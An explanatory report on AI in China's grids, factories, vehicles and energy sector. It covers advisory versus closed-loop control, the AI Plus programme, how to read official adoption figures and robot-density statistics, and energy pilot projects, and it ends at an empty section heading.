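# AI in China's factories, power grids, transport and other physical infrastructure: scale, evidence and oversight

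## What counts as AI in physical infrastructure, and who runs and regulates it in China

Chinese companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) in power grids, factories, mines, ports, railways and road vehicles. Its uses range from forecasting the next day's electricity demand to driving taxis without a human driver. In August 2025 the central government made spreading AI through the economy a national programme, called "AI Plus", and the 15th Five-Year Plan continues it to 2030. State-owned companies run most of the networks, private technology firms supply much of the software, and several ministries and many city governments share oversight.

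Engineers call this kind of machinery a cyber-physical system, meaning that software senses and controls physical equipment. NIST's *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), which a public working group wrote for the US standards institute, divides the work into sensing, computation and actuation. The system measures something, works out what to do, and moves a valve, a switch or a wheel. That movement changes what the sensors read next, and the cycle repeats. Timing matters more than in office software because a correct command can arrive too late to stop a cable from overheating.

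Most cyber-physical systems contain no AI. A robot arm that repeats a fixed welding programme is ordinary automation. An arm with a camera and a trained model that finds parts lying at random in a bin is an AI system, because its behaviour comes from examples as well as from an engineer's instructions. This matters in practice because an engineer can read a fixed rule and check it against every case it covers, but can learn very little from reading the numbers inside a trained neural network. She has to rely on tests, which cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

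### Advice and control

In advisory use, the AI forecasts, detects or recommends, and a person decides and acts. For example, dispatchers in a grid control room continuously match electricity supply to demand and keep the network within safe limits, so they need to know roughly how much power customers will want the next day. Huawei's sales page, *Industry Overview*, advertises AI that forecasts this demand, as well as wind and solar output. Suppose the model predicts a peak of 10,000 megawatts for tomorrow evening and the actual peak is 10,500. The dispatcher has compared the forecast with the weather report and kept some generators in reserve, and now calls on them. The error costs money, and a much larger one could do more than financial harm, but a person has several hours to check the forecast before it affects any equipment.

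Grid operators have less leeway with voltage, which they try to hold within about 5 per cent of its nominal value at every junction of the network by changing generator settings, switching equipment in and out, and adjusting transformers. In *Grid Mind* (2019), Shi and Wang described a controller they had built for this task at the US research arm of State Grid, China's largest grid company. The software learns by trial and error in a simulator. It reads voltages and power flows, then picks new generator settings. It loses points when any voltage strays outside the band, and many more when the simulated network has no workable solution. They reported that it began to master the problem after 10,000 practice rounds on a standard test network with 14 junctions and five generators, with demand varying at random between 60 and 120 per cent of normal.

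In that design the controller passes a suggested action, with its expected effect, to a supervisor for verification before it takes effect. The engineers planned for the controller to assist human operators in the medium term and, in the long term, to become the core of an automated grid operator that acts in under a second. Without the supervisor's check, the same software performs closed-loop control, in which the AI's output changes the equipment directly and no person approves each action. "Advisory" therefore describes how an operator has set up a system, and the operator can change that setup without changing the model. Anyone assessing a deployment needs to know which arrangement is in use, and cannot learn this from the product name. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the published paper on Grid Mind, reports results from simulation.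 It thanks two employees of State Grid's Jiangsu company for their ideas, so Chinese operating staff contributed to the work early on.

The main reason to remove human review is speed. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested learned controllers on operating data from the East China Grid, one of the most heavily loaded regional grids in the world. The controllers reached each decision in under 20 milliseconds, too fast for a human to review. Three of them corrected every frequency problem in the test set but left power lines overloaded in 68, 86 and 16 cases respectively. A controller can meet the target it was trained on while breaching a different limit, and in closed-loop use nobody can catch the breach before the controller acts.

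*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (Thayer and Overbye, 2020) found the method promising but not consistently better than conventional techniques. *RL2Grid* (2025), a paper introducing a test suite designed with French, British and German grid operators, found that existing learning methods still struggle with the hard physical limits of real networks.

Human control is not always safer, however. Simple protective devices have automatically disconnected faulty power lines for generations, and a slow human response can also harm people. In Shenzhen, a subsidiary of China Southern Power Grid, the country's second-largest grid company, tested a system that detects a fault, plans a response and switches customers to a backup supply by itself. The subsidiary said the system restored power in 17 seconds, a 95 per cent improvement on manual operation (China Daily,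 2025). If that means 95 per cent less time, the manual job takes nearly six minutes. The fault was simulated and the figures come from the operator, so the trial gives little idea of how the system would handle a real fault complicated by a broken sensor. Still, the trial used closed-loop control at a working Chinese substation, which is a step beyond testing only in simulation.

Connected machines can also fail together if they share software, a network or a supplier. This is called a common-cause failure. For example, a hundred driverless lorries controlled by one server may all stop when it does, whereas a port's human drivers would not all fall ill in the same minute. In 2017, NIST's working group pointed to two conditions that contribute to such failures, which are dependence on intermediaries owned by third parties and behaviour that appears only when many subsystems interact, as in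 a traffic jam. Advisory systems carry a milder version of this risk because dispatchers remain in control. Even so, if every provincial control room used the same forecasting model and it missed a cold front, dispatchers across the country would run short of power on the same evening.

### Owners, suppliers and regulators

The state owns most of the infrastructure through companies controlled by central, provincial or city governments. State Grid and China Southern, both under the central government, run nearly all of the national grid through provincial and city subsidiaries. State Grid Jiangsu, for example, recently enlarged a 500-kilovolt substation in Yangzhou to meet summer demand, according to Power Line's *SGCC and CSG complete 500 kV grid projects in Jiangsu and Guizhou* (2026). Railways belong mainly to one national company, while provinces and cities control most of the large port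 groups. Ownership of factories and vehicles is far more mixed.

| Sector | Main operators | Main supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | State Grid, China Southern Power Grid | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), National Energy Administration (NEA) |
| Factories | State and private manufacturers | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) |
| Mines | State coal and metals groups, local and private firms | National Mine Safety Administration |
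| Railways | China State Railway Group | National Railway Administration |
| Ports | Port groups, mostly under provinces and cities | Ministry of Transport, local port authorities |
| Automated road vehicles | State and private carmakers, robotaxi companies | MIIT (vehicles), Ministry of Public Security (traffic), Ministry of Transport (commercial services), cities (pilot permits) |

Private companies take part as suppliers. In *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, a brief from the National University of Singapore, Kong and Li (2026) list Huawei for chips and complete AI systems, Alibaba and Tencent for cloud services and models, Inspur for servers, and Baidu for models and automated driving. They also warn that customers can find it hard to leave a supplier once its components are tightly coupled. This matters if a few firms end up supplying most of the networks, because one fault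 could then affect many of them at once (common-cause failure).

The roles of operator and supplier overlap. State Grid has its own language model, Guangming, which drafts plans for connecting business customers in Changzhou within three to five minutes, according to TechNode Global's *AI-Powered Power Service Revolution Cuts Power Connection Plan Preparation*. Huawei advertises a similar product. Both are AI for grid companies, but neither controls switches. A statistic on "AI in the power sector" may well include them alongside the Shenzhen system.

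No single regulator covers AI across China's physical infrastructure. The NDRC and the NEA issued the plan for AI in energy, according to *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Eight bodies issued the corresponding plan for manufacturing, which CSET has also translated. They include MIIT, the NDRC, the internet regulator, the market regulator and the commission that holds the state's shares in central companies. The same government owns many of the operators, promotes the technology and supervises its safety. This gives ministries leverage that Western regulators often lack, since they can press a state company to act without going to court. But the officials who would have to slow a rollout may also be responsible for its success.

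### The AI Plus initiative

Premier Li Qiang's government first used the phrase "Artificial Intelligence+" in its 2024 work report. The programme dates from 21 August 2025, when the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) set out six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. The State Council, China's cabinet, put the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) in charge of coordination. Physical infrastructure is not a separate area. Factories and farm machinery come under industry, connected cars and robots under consumption, and city infrastructure and workplace safety monitoring under governance.

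The headline targets are for the penetration rate of "new generation" intelligent terminals and AI agents (devices with AI built in and software that carries out tasks for a user) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The State Council did not specify a denominator, so the rate could refer to devices in use, devices sold, or firms and households that own one. Its examples of terminals include phones, computers, wearables and home appliances as well as cars and robots. China could plausibly pass 70 per cent through phones alone, without any change to its electrical substations.

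Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the Berlin think tank MERICS, reads the numbers as aspirations that show officials and companies where to direct their efforts. Local governments' behaviour fits that reading. In its AI Plus action plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), the Chongqing Municipal Government promised more than 70 per cent by 2026, a year ahead of the national date, and more than 80 per cent by 2027. Its plan for the rest of the decade, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), repeats the national figure of 90 per cent for 2030. Setting an earlier target shows a city's loyalty to the programme, but not that it has more AI. Arcesati suggests output per worker as a better test than the number of robots.

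The 15th Five-Year Plan sets the longer-term framework for the initiative. *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the Stanford forum DigiChina, describes a five-year plan as a central orienting document that signals both targets and the tools for reaching them. The legislature passed the 15th plan on 12 March 2026, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The plan keeps the six areas and adds details relevant to physical infrastructure, including power system regulation and forecasts of renewable output. Its main table of twenty indicators omits the 70 and 90 per cent targets, and the closest entry is the digital economy's share of GDP. However, the March 2026 government work report promised wider use of terminals and agents and large-scale commercial application in key sectors, according to Xinhua's *China to advance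 smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

### How a pilot becomes a national programme

Projects usually start when a city or a state company offers a site, such as some streets, a terminal, a mine or a substation. Kong and Li credit these municipal pilots with opening up infrastructure, data and users at scale, and large companies in energy, telecoms and vehicles then bring in smaller suppliers. For automated vehicles, the city both hosts the pilots and issues the permits.

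The next stage takes place at national AI application pilot bases. China had more than 30 by December 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). A base provides a setting for trials, checks whether a product works there, and turns the results into standards that other firms can follow. The industrial software company Inspur Yunzhou is building one in Jinan that covers design, production control and business management software, with 20 demonstration projects planned as models for others to copy. At a news conference in November, NDRC officials said they would keep building bases in manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

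Successful cases can then spread through the hierarchy. Ministries write them into sector plans and standards, state companies can repeat a project across their subsidiaries, and provinces and cities issue plans of their own. The State Council told departments to summarise best practice and spread it "as appropriate".

Many pilots never get that far. Zhu Keli, who heads a Chinese economics institute, told Xinhua that many applications in the previous phase had remained sample projects. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's development research centre, attributed the difficulty in manufacturing more to strict data and reliability requirements, varied production settings and cost than to weakness in the large models. Varied settings also matter for safety. A system that worked in one mine has been shown to work only with that mine's rock, sensors and crew, and a standard based on it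 may depend on those conditions without anyone noticing. Copying one design across the country also creates the shared dependence that makes common-cause failures possible.

The State Council asked for both speed and caution. It called for better arrangements for "trial-and-error and fault tolerance", which in Chinese administrative usage generally means leniency towards people whose honest experiments fail. It also called for risk monitoring, emergency response and controls graded by type of use, and named opaque models and hallucinations (confident false outputs) among the dangers. Leniency makes good sense for a scheduling tool, but for a controller on a live grid its value depends on the limits placed on the experiment, which the document leaves to sector regulators.

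### The available evidence

Public evidence on these systems comes from sources with very different interests. Ministries publish figures, such as the NDRC's claim of more than 80 per cent AI penetration in key industries. Operators report their own results, usually favourable ones. Researchers run field trials and statistical studies, and security specialists test connected machines for weaknesses. Operating records and incident reports document what happened in daily service, where companies or authorities release them. Laws and standards set out what firms must do, though actual practice can differ considerably.

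## Official counts and surveys: how much AI is deployed

In early December 2026, Chinese state media published two very different figures for AI use in industry. On 1 December, Xinhua reported the NDRC's statement that the penetration rate of AI in "key industries" had passed 80 per cent. The next day, CCTV News' *6600家、超1.2万亿元！我国人工智能产业规模迈上新台阶* (2026) quoted Wei Wei, head of MIIT's science and technology department, who put adoption among manufacturers above a certain size at over 30 per cent.

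Officials had already given both figures on a single day in July, though the two outlets cited here each reported only one. At a Shanghai city government briefing, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC said that AI penetration in key industries had passed 80 per cent, according to etnet's *發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%* (2026). Gan Xiaobin of MIIT, apparently speaking at the same briefing, said that over 30 per cent of industrial firms used AI, according to Yicai's *我国规上工业企业人工智能应用普及率已超30%* (2026).

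### How both figures can be true

MIIT's figure covers firms "above designated size", a category in Chinese statistics for industrial firms with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about 3 million dollars) from their main business. English-language reports tend to make these firms sound bigger than they are. Yicai's *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026) reported that MIIT's chief engineer Wang Weiming gave the figure in July for manufacturers above designated size. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) reported the same statement as covering "major large and medium-sized enterprises", though most people would not consider a company with 3 million dollars in revenue even medium-sized. The threshold excludes the smallest workshops, which probably use less AI, so the rate for all Chinese manufacturers is likely to be lower than MIIT's.

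The NDRC's figure is much harder to interpret. In both reports, Wang did not name any industries or say whether the commission had counted companies, production lines or whole industries that use some AI.

Weighting firms by size could account for the entire gap. Suppose a sector has 30 large manufacturers with revenue of 280 million yuan each and 70 small ones with 30 million each. If all the large firms and none of the small ones use AI, an official could in good faith report adoption as 30 per cent, counting firms equally, or 80 per cent, weighting them by revenue.

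The gap could also come from different thresholds for counting a firm as an AI user. Eastmoney's *报告：近95%的企业已不同程度开启AI应用* (2026) reports a survey of firms across the economy by the recruitment company 51job. In about 41 per cent of firms a few employees were trying AI on their own initiative, in 23 per cent some departments used it routinely, and 31 per cent had gone further. Together, these groups make up the nearly 95 per cent of firms that have "begun using AI", while counting only the deepest users gives 31 per cent. Eastmoney gave no sample size, and the survey was not limited to industry, so the percentages themselves deserve little weight. But they show how one questionnaire can produce a figure above the NDRC's and another close to MIIT's.

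An average AI penetration rate for "key industries" also depends on which industries are included. China Daily's *AI integration improving productivity across sectors* (2025) excerpts an interview in which a Chinese business newspaper asked Sun Xin why AI penetration differed so much between sectors. Sun is a deputy chief engineer at the AI research centre of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute under MIIT. If sectors differ that much, an average that includes banking and telecoms could be well above the rate for manufacturing.

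Only the NDRC can say which of these explanations is right. Nobody can check the 80 per cent figure until it publishes the list and the test for "penetration", and until then the figure should be treated as evidence of official confidence and nothing more precise. The Global Times commentary *China's high AI penetration offers a new perspective on global industrial cooperation* nonetheless treats it as proof that adoption is already widespread in many sectors. MIIT's figure is the better guide to adoption in factories.

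Neither MIIT's figure nor any other published national rate separates advisory use from closed-loop control. A firm can count as an adopter whether its engineers use a chatbot to search maintenance manuals or a model sets a furnace's temperature by itself.

### Growth since the end of 2025

The AI adoption figure that MIIT gives publicly has hardly changed. In March 2026 the minister, Li Lecheng, said that more than 30 per cent of industrial firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to RTHK's *AI 'is now at the core of China's industrial strategy'* (2026). His officials still gave the figure as "over 30 per cent" in July and December.

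"Over 30" is only a minimum. Adoption could have risen from 31 to 39 per cent without any change in the wording, so the statements do not show that it stalled. Li and Gan also spoke of industrial firms, which include mines and utilities, while the statements of late July and December covered only manufacturers, so the four statements do not form a single series.

The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another state institute, publishes a more precise measure, the adoption rate of AI in "priority scenarios" in manufacturing. A scenario is a particular task, such as inspecting welds or scheduling production. Ma and Wang (2026), in *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*, reported that the rate had reached 34.2 per cent in the first half of 2026, up 5.5 percentage points from a year earlier.

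The Chinese phrase could mean either the share of priority tasks in which factories use AI or the share of firms that use AI in at least one such task. A factory that uses AI in three of its ten priority tasks would score 30 per cent by the first method and count as an adopter by the second. The centre's number is close to MIIT's, which is weak evidence that the two share a method.

The centre also found that 10.6 per cent of manufacturers above designated size were using large models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to change how they did business. If about a third of manufacturers use some AI, most of them must rely on older or narrower kinds, such as image recognition and forecasting. This does not necessarily mean they are behind, because a small model trained to spot cracks in glass can do that job faster and more cheaply than a general-purpose one, and engineers can test it more thoroughly.

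### Digital factories and smart factories

Higher percentages often refer to digitalisation, which covers any move from paper or manual work to software and connected machines. A firm can digitalise without adopting AI, for example by replacing paper stock cards with a database. CAICT found that 89.6 per cent of major industrial firms had made digital upgrades by December 2025, according to ECNS's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026). Carmakers had the highest share, at 94.4 per cent, just ahead of shipbuilders and electronics manufacturers.

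The same difference appears within the research centre's report. According to Ma and Wang, 86.3 per cent of firms had digital tools in research and design, 81.4 per cent in management and 69.5 per cent in production. These rates are two to two-and-a-half times the AI rate and close to the NDRC's 80 per cent, so the commission may have counted something nearer to digitalisation than to AI. That is only a guess, though the NDRC could easily rule it out.

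The count of "smart factories" is similarly ambiguous. Officials grade these factories in four tiers. By the end of 2025, China had more than 35,000 at the basic level, 8,200 at the advanced level, 500 at the excellence level, and 15 at the flagship level, according to World Journal's *AI領航… 中國累計建4.3萬智能工廠 樹立轉型標竿*. At a briefing covered in ITHome's *国家发改委：强化对 AI 就业替代风险监测预警*, Wang Ruomeng said the total had passed 56,000 by November 2026.

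Xie Cun, a department head at MIIT, said that AI had reached more than 70 per cent of business scenarios in the flagship factories, the top tier, World Journal reported. But only 15 of nearly 44,000 factories were in that tier. Four-fifths were in the lowest, for which the officials gave no AI rate. The rise to 56,000 is good evidence that factories are modernising under an official programme, but it doesn't measure how much AI they use.

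### Driver assistance in new cars

MIIT's count for cars is clearer because it covers equipment listed on a car's specification sheet. Global Times (2026) reported MIIT official Guo Shougang as saying that 70.5 per cent of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 functions by July 2026. A Level 2 car controls its steering and speed at the same time, but the driver must supervise throughout. Guo said 34.2 per cent had "navigate on autopilot", a more capable form of assistance that follows a route and changes lanes, still under the driver's supervision.

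The 70.5 per cent figure for Level 2 covers only new cars, so the share of all cars on the road is much lower. If a country replaces one car in fifteen each year, a single year's new cars with Level 2 would make up less than 5 per cent of the whole fleet. Sales from earlier years add to that, but the share of the fleet will remain below the share of new cars for a decade or more. Global Times omitted the word "new" from the 34.2 per cent figure, but Guo almost certainly meant new cars, since navigation functions could hardly have spread to a third of all China's cars so soon.

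Sales figures also don't measure how much drivers use the equipment. One owner of a Level 2 car may never switch on lane-keeping, while another may use it for an hour every day. For road safety, the distance driven with the system on would be a more useful denominator than the number of cars sold.

Phones and computers easily outnumber cars among the "intelligent terminals" in the AI Plus targets. Companies shipped more than 100 million AI phones, computers and similar devices in the first half of 2026, according to CCTV News.

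### Industrial robots

The best international series on factory automation comes from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body whose members include robot makers and national associations. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54 per cent of the world total, according to The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026). Installations rose by 20 per cent in 2025 to a record 354,000, 59 per cent of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Users in the United States installed 38,000 that year.

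These shares imply world totals of about 546,000 robot installations in 2024 and 600,000 in 2025. Countries outside China installed roughly 250,000 in both years, so nearly all of the global growth in 2025 came from China.

Three groups of customers bought 72 per cent of China's new robots. Electrical and electronics firms bought 96,400, up 16 per cent from the year before. The car industry bought 78,900, up 38 per cent, and metal and machinery firms bought 78,700, up 44 per cent, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). Domestic brands supplied 195,000 of all new robots, or 55 per cent, down from about 57 per cent the year before. Although Chinese policy emphasises self-reliance, sales of foreign robots grew by 27 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for domestic ones.

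Robot counts are a proxy for automation and do not measure AI, because the federation counts fixed-programme arms and AI-guided ones alike. They also omit software that schedules a steel mill or balances voltage on a power grid, which may have far greater physical consequences than a single arm. The federation expects Chinese makers to move towards "physical AI", meaning AI that acts through machines, but its installation figures do not show how far they have done so.

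### Robot density and its denominator

Robot density is the number of working industrial robots per 10,000 people employed in manufacturing, so it can be used to compare countries of very different sizes. The 2024 figures below come from The Robot Report, and the 2025 figures come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026).

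| Country | Robots per 10,000 workers, 2024 | Robots per 10,000 workers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Germany | 449 | 469 |
| Japan | 446 | 452 |
| United States | 307 | 323 |
| China | 166 | 193 |

The 2025 figure puts China 19th in the world. In November 2024, the federation published a density of 470 for China in 2023, which ranked third, ahead of Germany and Japan. The ranking fell even though Chinese factories had more robots in 2024 than in 2023.

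The published density fell by nearly two-thirds between the two editions, although the number of robots rose by about 15 per cent, because the federation switched to a workforce figure more than three times as large, which it now takes from China's National Economic Census. China had about 1.76 million working robots in 2023 and about 2.03 million at the end of 2024. The published densities of 470 and 166 robots per 10,000 workers therefore imply workforces of about 37 million and 122 million.

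The figures for 2025 are consistent with the new base of 122 million workers. If no robots had been retired, the 354,000 new ones would have raised the total to about 2.38 million, or 195 per 10,000 workers, close to the 193 the federation published. With the old base of 37 million workers, the same robots would have given a density of around 630, and China would rank third, between Singapore at 873 and Germany at 469.

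The census figure is the better denominator for measuring how automated Chinese manufacturing is on average, because the sector employs well over 100 million people. On that basis, China's robot density is above the world average of 152 but well below that of the most automated countries. China is catching up quickly. The federation reports that its density rose 147 per cent between 2020 and 2025, which implies a density of about 78 in 2020.

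The 59 per cent share of installations and the 19th place are both correct, so people can make China look dominant or backward by choosing which one to quote. A country with a vast manufacturing workforce can buy most of the world's robots and still have relatively few per worker. Comparisons with other countries also need some care, because South Korea's density fell by 13 per cent in a single year. Scrapped robots are hard to credit for a fall that large, so the federation may have revised the worker count it uses for South Korea too.

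### Is China's lead in adoption real?

Chinese officials claim a lead in using AI as well as in making it. CCTV News, quoted in ITHome's report on the November briefing, said China was at the global forefront in how fast it develops AI and how widely it applies it. Wang Ruomeng argued at the briefing that AI had moved beyond isolated pilots and now linked research, production and distribution.

Xinhua's *AI应用加速渗透三大产业 场景与规模优势显现* (2026) quotes the chief product officer of AVEVA, a foreign supplier of industrial software, calling China's firms "extremely active and forward-looking". AVEVA has opened a research centre in China and has a commercial interest in praising its customers there. He also said that, worldwide, industrial AI had largely failed to deliver the promised efficiency.

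Sceptics mostly accept that many firms have started using AI, but doubt that they use it extensively. *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications*, Zhu's (2026) analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, uses CAICT data to show where companies apply AI. Production's share of AI applications rose from 19.9 per cent in 2024 to 25.9 per cent in 2025. Research and marketing had larger shares, a pattern Zhu describes as "high at both ends, low in the middle". In production, firms mostly used AI to tune existing processes and seldom redesigned the whole system.

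If three-quarters of applications are outside production, a national adoption rate mostly measures office work. A failure there may produce a bad advertisement or a flawed design, which somebody can correct before it affects a machine. But the rise of six percentage points in one year suggests that the balance is changing and that the physical share of the risk is growing.

Chinese specialists make similar criticisms. In Global Times' *Firms unveil large models, agents at WMC in Hefei* (2026), Pan Helin of the China Society of Industrial Economics said that AI was still better at "talking" than "doing". At the same event in Hefei, the carmaker Chery said that its staff had created over 5,000 "digital employees" that together completed more than 14,000 tasks a day, or fewer than three each. Chery's research head said that the company used to count how often people queried the AI and now counts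 the work it does. The new measure is better, but it depends on what Chery counts as a task.

Arcesati also suggests that targets may inflate enthusiasm. She notes that local governments short of cash are rushing to join AI Plus while many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit. She does not accuse anybody of falsifying data, but a city that promises 70 per cent penetration and also decides what counts as penetration can most easily keep its promise without false data, by using a loose definition. The economist Zhu Keli, quoted by Xinhua, warned against putting concepts before practical results, particularly in schools, hospitals and public administration. He expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first, because they have clear problems and can measure the benefit.

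The claim that AI is concentrated in large firms is plausible but harder to test with the official counts, because they exclude companies below the revenue threshold and don't break down those above it by size. Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) also names cost and varied uses as obstacles, and both would hit small firms harder. A board member of the German IT company adesso told Xinhua that machines and software in many factories use incompatible data formats, which leaves AI stuck in pilot projects. A workshop with forty employees would find it harder to pay for fixing this than a large group that can spread the cost over dozens of plants.

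Surveys that include small firms would give a better picture of how much AI is deployed. The Hefei team of the National Bureau of Statistics surveyed 200 large, medium and small manufacturers in 2026, and Wei (2026) reported that AI had clearly improved the city's manufacturing. But these results cannot represent China as a whole, because Hefei has an AI industrial park and many subsidies, and its province, Anhui, ranks fifth in the country for AI in priority manufacturing scenarios.

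Comparisons with other countries do not settle the matter either. A survey by the German research institute ifo found that 58.7 per cent of German manufacturers used AI in 2026, according to the Greek outlet reporter.gr (2026). That would put Germany far ahead of China on MIIT's figure and far behind on the NDRC's. Neither comparison means much, because the German survey counted free tools, which almost half of the firms using AI had adopted, and the most common uses included correspondence, programming and looking things up. Large German firms reported more use than small ones (67.2 against 51.2 per cent), but medium-sized firms reported the least, so even in Germany size does not fully explain the differences in use.

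Shallow use is also common outside China. Only about 20 per cent of industrial companies worldwide use AI at scale in their core business, according to McKinsey research cited by Xinhua. A Chinese factory with a chatbot in the office and a single trial on the production line may therefore be fairly typical worldwide.

In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding distinguishes a country's ability to invent technology from its ability to spread it through the economy, and argues that people who look only at invention misjudge national power. One of his examples is the Soviet Union after the Second World War, whose scientific successes led outsiders to overrate its economy. Ding found that China, too, was much stronger at invention than at diffusion. AI Plus, which began two years later, is meant to correct this weakness, so his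 finding describes the programme's starting point. The rise from 28.7 to 34.2 per cent in priority manufacturing scenarios is modest evidence that diffusion has since improved, but the figures come from an institute of the same government that runs the programme.

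## Power and energy: what operators and planners report

Energy companies and planners describe many of their uses of AI individually, which shows more about what the software does than national adoption rates do. They have good reason to try AI, because China's power system is getting harder to run. Dispatchers once balanced it with a fairly small fleet of large coal and hydroelectric plants. They now must also handle vast numbers of wind and solar installations whose output changes with the weather. *Deep dive*, an analysis by the policy consultancy Trivium China, gives this as the core reason energy came so early in the AI Plus programme.

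### From five models to 93 pilots

The central document is the NDRC and National Energy Administration's *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), issued two weeks after the launch of AI Plus. It covers power grids, wind and solar power, hydropower, thermal power, nuclear power, coal, and oil and gas. An eighth field, "new business formats", includes battery storage and virtual power plants, in which an operator coordinates many small devices as if they were one power station.

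On 25 November 2025 the National Energy Administration (NEA) asked provincial governments and state companies to propose uses for AI, and those it shortlisted could receive state funding, according to Dialogue Earth's *China seeks scalable AI models to support power sector*. The NEA condensed the proposals into 51 "high-value scenarios", which it published in May 2026 with its *关于发布“人工智能+”能源高价值场景清单和组织开展试点申报工作的通知* (2026). An energy company with one of these tasks could then team up with an AI supplier and apply to run a pilot. Provincial energy authorities and the head offices of central state companies each forwarded up to ten applications.

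After an expert review, the NEA published a list of 93 projects for public comment in early November, according to National Business Daily's *国家能源局公示“人工智能+”能源试点项目清单* (2026). *华能8个项目入选国家能源局“人工智能+”能源试点* (Yi, 2026) reports that the final list, dated 27 November, also has 93 projects, eight of them from the state generator Huaneng. The others include two systems for coordinating maintenance across offshore wind farms and a scheme to manage renewable power for data centres in Ningxia, according to *涉及储能、绿氢！国家能源局公布93个“人工智能+”能源试点项目* (Hu, 2026).

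Officials' counts appear to far exceed two of the plan's 2027 goals. The figure for models comes from an NEA report covered in Global Times' *China has 42 intelligent computing clusters with 10,000-card scale* (2026).

| Goal for 2027 | Count published in 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 5 specialised large models in "deep application" | "Dozens" of models deployed |
| At least 10 demonstration projects that others can copy | 93 pilots selected |
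| Ways to apply AI in 100 typical scenarios | 51 scenarios listed |

These comparisons are not like for like. The two bodies did not define "deep application", so the number of models companies have installed does not show whether the first goal has been met. A pilot is a project a company has committed to carry out, and it becomes a demonstration only if it works well enough to copy. The 93 pilots also do not bring the scenario count close to 100, because several projects can tackle the same task, as the two offshore wind systems do.

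China Daily seems to have reported the plan's targets for 2027 as results. It said the NDRC and the NEA had announced that China "has preliminarily established" a system of innovation combining energy and AI. That wording, and a later sentence in the article about computing power and technical breakthroughs, closely match those targets.

In 2026, the NDRC, National Energy Administration, MIIT and National Data Bureau extended the programme with their *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy*. The use of AI in energy should be "considerably improved" by 2030, according to The Star's *AI integration plan for China energy sector*, but this goal is so loose that it would be hard to miss.

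### Forecasting wind, water and demand

AI is well suited to forecasting because grid companies have long records to train it on and can check each forecast within hours or days. Small errors in a weather forecast can cause large errors in the power forecast. The power in moving air rises with the cube of its speed, so if a forecaster expects wind of 10 metres per second and gets 9, the turbines have about 27 per cent less power available (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). A model trained on a wind farm's past output can also learn local effects, such as a ridge that shelters half the turbines from a north wind.

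The planners mostly describe advisory use here, but they also want to combine weather forecasts, power forecasts, "smart trading" and maintenance in one system. If the trading software acts on a forecast automatically, an error can affect a power station's commitments before anyone has checked the forecast.

Forecasts also help hydroelectric companies, which can hold back water while the sun shines and release it after dark if they know roughly how much rain is coming. The Yalong River Hydropower Development Company has switched on an AI operating model for a combined hydro, wind and solar base in Sichuan with a capacity of about 10 gigawatts. Philenews' *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη αλλάζει το ενεργειακό τοπίο στην Κίνα* calls it China's first for a base that combines these sources.

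That description would fit either a model that proposes a schedule for staff to approve or one that controls the turbines itself. The difference matters because a sudden release of water can endanger people downstream. The base is also on the November list of pilots, so the NEA evidently thinks its intelligent operation still has to be demonstrated.

### Spotting faulty equipment

Grid companies photograph power lines with drones and fixed cameras, and use trained models to search the pictures for damage such as cracked insulators. China Southern offers defect detection as part of its large model, according to the Emirates News Agency's *中国加快人工智能在能源领域的应用* (2026), which relays a CCTV report. The NDRC and the NEA also want companies to identify faults from the sound of equipment and to send robots to remote sites.

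Accuracy is a poor measure of this work because most photographs show no defects. For example, if 100 of 10,000 photographs show a defect, a model that finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others (198 photographs) is 97.9 per cent accurate. A model that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate. The first model reduces the number of photographs staff have to examine from 10,000 to 288, but an engineer would also want to know that it missed ten defects.

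Inspection is advisory in that a person orders the repair. But if staff look only at the flagged pictures, nobody reviews the other 9,712, and the model in practice makes the decision for those. The operator can limit this risk by having people check a random sample of the unflagged pictures, which would also help it estimate how many defects the model misses.

The planners also intend to use software agents that detect a problem, decide what to do and carry it out. One of the November pilots is a step towards this. State Grid's Zhejiang company is developing agents that decide how to handle defects in ultra-high-voltage direct-current equipment and work with inspection robots, according to *国网浙江电力6个项目入选国家能源局“人工智能+”能源试点项目清单* (Xu and Zhang, 2026). Direct-current lines at this voltage carry bulk power over long distances, so both a missed fault and a needless shutdown can be costly.

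### A dispatcher's assistant in Jiaxing

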